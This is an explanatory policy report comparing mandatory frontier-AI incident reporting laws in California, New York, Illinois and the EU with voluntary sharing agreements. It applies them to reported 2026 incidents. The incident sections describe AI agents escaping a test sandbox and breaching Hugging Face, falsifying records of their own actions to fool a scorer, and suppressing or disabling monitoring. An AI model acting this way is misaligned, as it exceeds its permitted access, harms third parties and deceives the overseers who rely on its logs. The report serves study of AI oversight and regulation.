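# Mandatory reporting laws and voluntary sharing of frontier AI risk information with governments

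## How a duty to report differs from voluntary sharing

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and only a handful of companies train them. Those companies are the first to learn what a model can do and how it misbehaves, because they run the tests, keep the logs, and often have staff work with the model before customers see it. Governments would have to respond if such a model helped somebody make a weapon or attack a power grid, but they see little of this evidence unless a company shares it.

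*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, describes how lawmakers may entrench bad policy if they act early but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. More evidence would help, but much of the expertise needed to produce it is inside AI companies. A good deal therefore depends on whether companies give governments information because a law requires it or because they choose to.

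### Three kinds of information

An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, such as when someone steals a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) and people get hurt, or when a developer loses control of a model. California's SB 53 calls the four kinds of event that developers must report "critical safety incidents", while the EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident".

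A risk assessment concerns harm that has not happened. For example, a company might test whether its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, then record its conclusions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident of a listed kind will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

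Companies also publish safety frameworks and reports that accompany new models, and officials get the same public version as everyone else. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details from these documents if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full text for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the state in confidence and are exempt from California's public records law, so they can include information that companies would not publish.

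Reporting duties are easier to write for incidents than for assessments. An incident has a date of discovery, so the law can set a deadline that runs from it. An assessment exists only if the company carries one out, so a company that assessed nothing would have very little to send under a duty to report "any assessment". SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess the risks of internal use.

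### What makes reporting mandatory

Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to give a public authority specified information, with a penalty for failing to do so. A complete duty sets out who must report, what event or finding triggers a report, who receives it, how soon it is due, what it must contain and what the penalty is.

California's SB 53 makes incident reporting a legal duty for frontier developers, which are companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. They must tell the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails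 to report. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers. A frontier developer with lower revenue has the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no fine for ignoring it, so this duty does not fully meet the definition above.

Voluntary sharing means giving a government risk information that no law requires the company to give, even if the company is under considerable pressure to share it. Discussing a federal scheme for early access to new models, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials might use the review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. That is possible, but a company that refuses a soft mandate risks official displeasure, whereas a large developer that hides an incident from California risks a lawsuit, so it seems worth keeping separate terms for pressure and legal duty.

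SB 53 restricts what frontier developers say voluntarily. They may stay silent where no reporting duty applies, but they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

### The voluntary channels in late 2026

The simplest channel is unprompted notice, where a company decides to tell someone. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that one of its agents had gone rogue, as the journalist Sandle reported. Outsiders see only public announcements like these, because a private call to an official stays unknown unless somebody mentions it later. The company chooses when to share, with whom and in how much detail. Because it promised nothing,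 it can share less next time without withdrawing from any commitment.

Testing agreements are more regular. In the United States, a small center at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handles them. The center began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump, and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the two older partnerships continue under updated memoranda.

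These agreements give the government access to the model itself. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before and after release, with support for testing in classified settings. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can see what a model would do for someone who had bypassed them. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The companies also benefit. NIST (2025) pointed to security improvements that OpenAI and Anthropic had made because of CAISI's work with its British counterpart. That is decent evidence that the agreements do some good, although it comes from the agency and the companies it tests.

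The US center that receives this voluntarily shared information is fragile. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials told the AP that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Outsiders therefore now have little way of learning what the center's testers conclude from the information companies share.

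A company could presumably stop supplying models without breaking any law, though it would probably lose goodwill with the federal government. NIST's May announcement cites no statute that obliges developers to take part, and it mentions neither exit terms nor a penalty for leaving.

President Trump created another federal channel on June 2, 2026, when he signed an executive order on early access. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, developers may ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and may then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Officials set the threshold through a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. The order's legal status is clear because a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking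 Government Review of AI Models* rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. How the order works in practice is harder to judge because the framework is not public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalized it in August but had still not published it on September 10.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on September 29, mostly does not provide for voluntary sharing with the government. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a plan built around internal controls and independent audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies later accepted. By December 31, each company is to form an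 internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards in place and aim for a review by an independent board committee. These steps send information to the company's own managers, auditors and directors, but do not commit the company to tell the government what they find.

Britain also relies on voluntary agreements. Its AI Security Institute gets access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others before release. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* promises the institute priority technical access and runs for 36 months. The government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is vaguer and lists things the partnership "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information. Both memoranda,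 like the government's memorandum with Anthropic, state that they are voluntary and not legally binding, so a court would not enforce them against a company that stopped cooperating. However, the OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda leave room for separate binding agreements, which could require more of a company.

British critics have noted how much the UK's voluntary system depends on goodwill. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator with power to compel access to models for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

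The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 are now mostly of historical interest. Sixteen companies had joined the White House commitments by the time FedScoop published *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, which noted that the testing agreements went further because they let the government review models.

### Cases on the border

Under SB 53, a frontier developer "is encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving models below the frontier threshold. These reports go to the same state office as the reports the law requires, probably on the same form, but they are voluntary because a developer that doesn't file them breaks no rule.

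The clause also has a drafting problem. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident by reference to frontier models, so on a literal reading, an incident involving a non-frontier model can never qualify. The California Legislature presumably meant the clause to cover the same kinds of events in non-frontier models. But the exemption from public records law covers reports of a "critical safety incident", so a cautious company lawyer might wonder whether a voluntary report about a non-frontier model would stay confidential. The Act's whistleblower chapter avoids this problem because it defines the same term by reference to foundation models in general.

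Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the reporting it covers is mostly mandatory. Providers of general-purpose AI models may sign and follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models, which the Act classes as models with systemic risk, undertake to send the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework, a report on each model before release, and reports of serious incidents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. A company that declines to sign, or signs and later leaves, gives up one way of proving compliance but must still meet the Act's requirements, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2, 2026. Reporting under the Code is therefore mandatory wherever the Act itself requires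 the information, though companies can choose how to show compliance.

SB 53 could turn voluntary federal guidance into a binding rule. Cal OES may designate a federal guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident rule if the document's standards are at least as strict. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document, after which failing to meet it violates California law. Federal agreements can also weaken the state's duties, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. It is unclear whether a testing memorandum counts as such a contract, but if it does, a confidentiality term in it could limit what the developer must report to the state.

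### How California moved to compulsion

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a frontier AI safety law, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. He also convened a group of experts to suggest something more workable. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley.

Their final report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, came out on June 17, 2025. It endorsed no particular bill. Its main idea was "trust but verify," meaning that companies should design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies should have the means to check. The group also warned that evidence of weapons and loss-of-control risks had grown since its draft three months earlier.

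Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt a narrower bill, SB 53, around these recommendations. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from July 2025, presented the bill as writing into law what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised voluntarily, so that every large developer would face the same rules. The July draft sent incident reports to the Attorney General, but the final version, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, sends them to Cal OES.

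In the Act, the Legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that "not all developers" were reporting in a way that was consistent and sufficient to protect the public. It therefore concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardized. It faulted only some developers and named no company or lapse. Its example of voluntary practice was publishing frameworks, which anyone can read. The Legislature gave a different reason for requiring incident reports, which was that authorities need to learn of emerging dangers promptly to respond to them. That reason would hold even if every company had behaved well so far.

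The California law requires developers to describe their risks and incidents and protects employees who speak up, but it gives no state official a right to test a model. The voluntary agreements with CAISI and the British institute go further on this point. Ziosi and the Carnegie co-authors, including Cuéllar, accept that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

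New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, but the federal government has not. Davis Wright Tremaine observed that the June 2026 order left out a national "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models, which the administration had earlier talked of exploring.

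## What California, New York, Illinois and the EU require developers to report

The United States has no national standard, so the legal duty to report comes from state law. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws follow on January 1, 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three and finds that each includes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Other states may follow, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions, so this section starts with SB 53.

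### California's SB 53

The threshold of 10^26 computing operations applies as soon as a company begins training a model on which it intends to use that much computing. The total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only the company's own computing counts, so the law presumably doesn't cover a business that lightly adapts somebody else's frontier model. The $500 million revenue test for large developers is based on the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue.

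A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model kills or injures someone.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

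A risk counts as catastrophic under the Act only if it involves a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The Act excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It also does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

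Legislators narrowed SB 53's list of reportable incidents late in the bill's passage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. One limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm. The committee did not name the categories, but they are probably stolen weights and loss of control, because both are now reportable only if they cause a death or an injury.

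The harm requirement greatly limits what developers must report to the state. If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer would have no duty to tell Cal OES until somebody got hurt. The developer also would not have to report a model that escaped control and destroyed a company's data, unless the damage was large enough to be catastrophic. Deception is the only category that requires no harm, but it has three other conditions.

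The same amendments raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and replaced public assessments of internal-use risk with confidential summaries.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of a developer that detects that its model helped develop a bioweapon. The committee explained that the developer would alert law enforcement first and then still have its 15 days to file with the state.

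The example doesn't fit the Act's final text very well, because the 24-hour duty applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred. A bioweapon that has not yet harmed anyone is hard to place in any of the four categories of incident, unless the model also deceived its developer. Any sensible company would call the police anyway, but the Act does not clearly require it to do so before anyone is harmed, when the call would help most.

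The four items required in a report could fit in one paragraph. The Act does not require developers to report the cause of the incident or what they did in response. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report but does not have to.

Members of the public can report incidents through the same mechanism. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The committee traced this arrangement to the expert group that Governor Newsom convened, which recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users.

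Large developers must send their internal-use summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate in writing. The committee thought these summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may appear well before a model's release, while the public transparency reports cover only released models. The Act does not specify what a summary must include, so two companies could comply with documents of very different quality.

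California's Attorney General or Cal OES may share confidential incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The Legislature did not mention internal-use summaries in that clause, so it is unclear whether Cal OES could forward a worrying summary to a federal agency with the expertise to judge it.

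From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are few frontier developers, the report may have to be rather vague to keep them anonymous.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that can face it, so it is not much of a deterrent by itself. A lawsuit from the Attorney General would presumably harm a company's reputation more than its finances.

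If Cal OES designates a federal substitute for California's incident-reporting rule, the state might stop receiving incident reports, because the substitute does not have to require any reports to California. Developers would still have to send internal-use summaries, because that duty is in a different section of the Act.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on March 27, 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, the amendment brought key definitions into line with California's but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law and covers the same four kinds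 of incident. Like California's law, it counts stolen weights or loss of control only if they cause death or injury. The Act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

The Act says a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of a determination that it has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning enough facts to establish a reasonable belief that it has.

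Suppose engineers find evidence in the logs on Monday that a model disabled its own monitoring and hid the fact, and the company's lawyers conclude on Friday that this was a critical safety incident. If the deadline runs from reasonable belief, the report is probably due on Thursday, before the lawyers have finished, but if it runs from the determination, the company has until the following Monday. The Act joins the two with "or" and does not say that the earlier one governs. A company might rely on the later date, but a court would probably reject that reading because it would leave the reasonable-belief test with no effect. A company could make a similar argument about "discovering" in California's law, though the difference matters less there because the company has 15 days to report.

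The 24-hour duty to warn an appropriate authority is the same as California's, and so are the four items in a report.

In New York, incident reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must also send the office summaries of internal-use risk every three months. A developer can ask for a different schedule, but the office has to agree to it, whereas California lets developers set their own. The office may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies at its discretion, which avoids the uncertainty in California's text. Both kinds of document are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The office will begin publishing annual reports in 2028.

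New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's name, offices, main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed and divides its running costs among them. It can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a filing. Registration gives officials contacts at each company and a budget that doesn't depend entirely on the legislature, but it doesn't by itself give them information about risk.

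The most important difference may be the power to make rules. New York's office can consider additional reporting requirements, such as requiring developers to provide information after an incident or transmit their safety frameworks, if it decides these would help safety and transparency. In California, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that legislators had removed the Attorney General's power to change, by regulation, which developers the bill covers. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to those definitions. New York could therefore ask for fuller incident reports without passing a new law, although it probably could not use this power to rewrite the statutory definition of an incident.

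If a large developer fails to report, the attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, smaller frontier developers must also report but face no such penalty.

New York may also accept a federal incident rule as a substitute. If it does, companies must send the office copies of their federal reports when they file them, so New York would keep receiving the information, whereas California might not.

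### Illinois's SB 315

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Most of the Act resembles the California and New York laws, including its definition of a critical safety incident and its penalties, which follow New York's scale.

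Illinois has a simpler reporting trigger than New York. The 72-hour deadline always runs from when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Developers send the report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and both must review it. They register every year, instead of every two years as in New York.

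From January 1, 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor annually. The auditor sees unredacted material and reports on whether the company has complied with the section of the law on frameworks and internal-use summaries. The company must send a redacted copy of the report to both state offices within 30 days of receiving it. This gives Illinois an outside account of the company's conduct, which the other states lack. The duty to report incidents is in a separate section of the law. The auditor will look at incidents insofar as the company's framework describes how to identify and respond to them, but does not have to certify that the company reported every incident it should have.

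Illinois's requirement that developers publish a framework also starts in 2028, a year after incident reporting. During 2027, Illinois will therefore rely on the California and New York frameworks to ensure that developers have any internal-use assessments to summarize.

Illinois has the strictest conditions for accepting federal rules in place of its own. The federal rules must require independent audits as well as incident reporting, and a company that follows them satisfies the entire Illinois law, not just the part about incidents.

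### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Officials can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or its number of business users. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

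Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of these models to track and document serious incidents and to report the relevant information, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

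- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

When harm has occurred, the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), is much broader than the American list. A single death is enough, the link to the model can be indirect, and property damage does not need to approach $1 billion. But the definition has no equivalent of California's deception category, so a model's deception of its developer would not count as a serious incident if it was caught before the model harmed anyone.

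The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for the Act's vague requirement to report "without undue delay". They run from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the Code also covers cases where the provider only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model led to the harm. An initial report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Cybersecurity breaches are not on the Act's own list of serious incidents. The Code gives theft of model weights as an example of one, including theft by the model itself, so a signatory should report a serious theft that would not be reportable under California's law until someone was injured.

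Reporting under the Code is also much more extensive than under the American laws. The initial report covers the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, and what the provider has done or recommends that authorities do. The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report, with a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of resolution. The Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents in November 2025.

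The AI Office learns about risks that have not yet caused harm mainly through the Model Report, which a signatory prepares before putting a model with systemic risk on the market. The report describes the model and how the company assessed and reduced the risks, includes available reports from external evaluators, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must update it if there is reason to think this justification no longer holds. The report is fuller than the summaries that American states receive, but it is tied to market release, while the state summaries specifically cover companies' internal use of their models.

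Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the whole Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident reporting deadlines and the Model Report requirement. Meta declined to sign. It is still subject to Article 55, but not to the Code's fixed reporting deadlines.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model directly, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of the three state laws gives officials comparable access to a model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but few of today's frontier models are that old.

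### Whistleblowers, and the four regimes side by side

These duties depend on the company recognizing an incident and admitting to it, so whistleblower protection is an important check on unreported incidents. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees have reasonable cause to report a violation to the state Attorney General or a federal authority. California's protection originally covered contractors, but late amendments removed them. New York's amended Act has no whistleblower section. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act.

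| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Determination, or reasonable belief, that a critical safety incident has occurred | Reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | Under the Code, awareness of the model's involvement in a serious incident |
| **Deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours to warn an authority of imminent danger | 72 hours; same 24-hour duty | 72 hours; same 24-hour duty | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
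| **Recipient** | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Content** | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use; separate internal-use summaries from large developers | Same as California; the office can consider more requirements | Date, reasons and description; form also covers internal use; separate summaries and redacted audit reports from large developers | Under the Code, harm, chain of events, model's role and response, then root cause; separate Model Report |
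| **Confidentiality** | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from freedom of information law | Exempt, but companies publish redacted audit reports | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation; large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; large developers only | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

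## How the reporting rules applied to incidents in 2026

### The Hugging Face breach under SB 53

California's law had been in force for just over six months when AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little human direction) attacked its servers between July 11 and July 13, 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attributes about 95% of the agents to an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

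Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the alert from the company's own monitoring to July 19. Staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21. The agents got into five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but nobody was hurt.

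Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident are easy to rule out. Access to weights and loss of control count only if someone is hurt, so it doesn't matter that OpenAI had clearly lost control of these agents, or whether they reached any weights when they took over one of its research clusters. The breach is a little closer to the remaining kind of the three, a catastrophic risk that materializes, because the Act's list includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. But the harm was far below the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

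That leaves deception. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI examined its conditions within days of OpenAI's announcement, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), and found it uncertain whether each one was met. They noted, for instance, that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

Later evidence makes it easier to show deception. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify records of their own actions, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. The agents were mainly trying to fool the program that scored the test. Records of agents' actions seem to be part of how a developer monitors them, though a company lawyer could argue that a scoring program is neither a control nor monitoring.

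The law's exception for evaluations almost certainly doesn't cover the breach, even though it happened during a test. The exception applies only to the deception category, and only where the deception occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure whether agents could exploit a specified flaw in a target program, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, and METR reports that the instructions clearly ruled out other approaches. Some press coverage nonetheless suggested that the breach fell outside the law because it happened during a test, and KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

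The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach was far from mass injury or enormous property damage, given how little harm it did. But OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. That description would make it awkward for the company to argue that the breach revealed no material increase in the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack.

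Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, was more definite. He said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. An agency spokesperson later told the outlet that SB 53 is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't explain which reporting condition the breach failed to meet. Snow also spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence of falsified records. His conclusion may well be right, but the deception category is less clear than he suggested, and no court has interpreted it.

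A reporting duty probably wouldn't have informed California any sooner. If the state's 15-day deadline ran from July 20, when OpenAI made the connection, it fell on August 4, two weeks after the company disclosed the incident publicly. New York's 72-hour deadline, had it been in force, would have fallen on July 23. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet. Reporting these warning signs then could have alerted officials before the attack, but they fit the legal definition even less well.

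### What OpenAI shared by choice

OpenAI published far more than SB 53 would have required it to report. Its July announcement was brief, and Arnold and Llerena listed about a dozen groups of unanswered questions, including how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and whether it had seen similar behavior before. The company answered many of them on August 26. It admitted that some of its main monitoring tools had not covered these tests, and said the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A report to Cal OES with only the four required items could have left all of this out.

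It is less clear what OpenAI told governments privately. KQED reported that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but the article names no agency and gives no date. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the victim also reported the attack to law enforcement. At least some European lawmakers heard nothing in advance. According to TNW's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

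OpenAI also let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate at the company for six days. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data. Their review is the best independent evidence of how the agents behaved.

The terms left out much of what a regulator would want to know, though. Under an agreement reached on July 29, the investigators addressed seven questions, mostly about the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the period June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warning signs in May and the later compromise of its own infrastructure. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, or whether the company had investigated and fixed the problem properly. Nathan Calvin, general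 counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but barely addressed OpenAI's organizational failures.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that concern about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators affected some of its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its findings and deserves credit for disclosing this. But an investigator who depends on invitations has a reason to be tactful that a government inspector with a right of entry would not have.

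### What subpoenas and information requests added

Some officials asked for more information. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI about how it secures and monitors its testing environments. Mission Local reported that members of Congress had demanded key records "to little avail".

State attorneys general can use subpoenas to compel companies to provide information. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) announced a subpoena on August 24, two days before OpenAI published its full account. California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued it on November 16.

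Xinhua reports that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

This gap is the strongest evidence so far that investigators with legal powers learn things that companies don't volunteer. Still, the numbers come from one side of a lawsuit and depend heavily on what counts as losing control. Bonta was also comparing what OpenAI told investigators with what it told the public, so federal testers may already have known about some of the incidents it hadn't made public. The press accounts also don't establish whether OpenAI gave the larger figure in response to the subpoena or at another point in the investigation.

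SB 53's reporting duty seems to have played no part in the lawsuit. Bonta's office used its general investigative powers after the breach was public, and press accounts of the suit mention only claims of unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). The company also said it would continue to share information with Bonta's office.

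The complaint mentions another discovery that may be closer to SB 53's deception category than the Hugging Face breach is. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If any agent did this covertly during ordinary work, a testing exception would not be at issue, and it would be hard to deny that the agent had subverted monitoring. OpenAI could still dispute whether the event showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

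The European Commission's AI Office also judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of October 14. The office sent information requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident and to Anthropic about its models' unauthorized access to three organizations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission can fine a provider that supplies incomplete information, so a company has more reason to answer these requests carefully than a legislator's letter.

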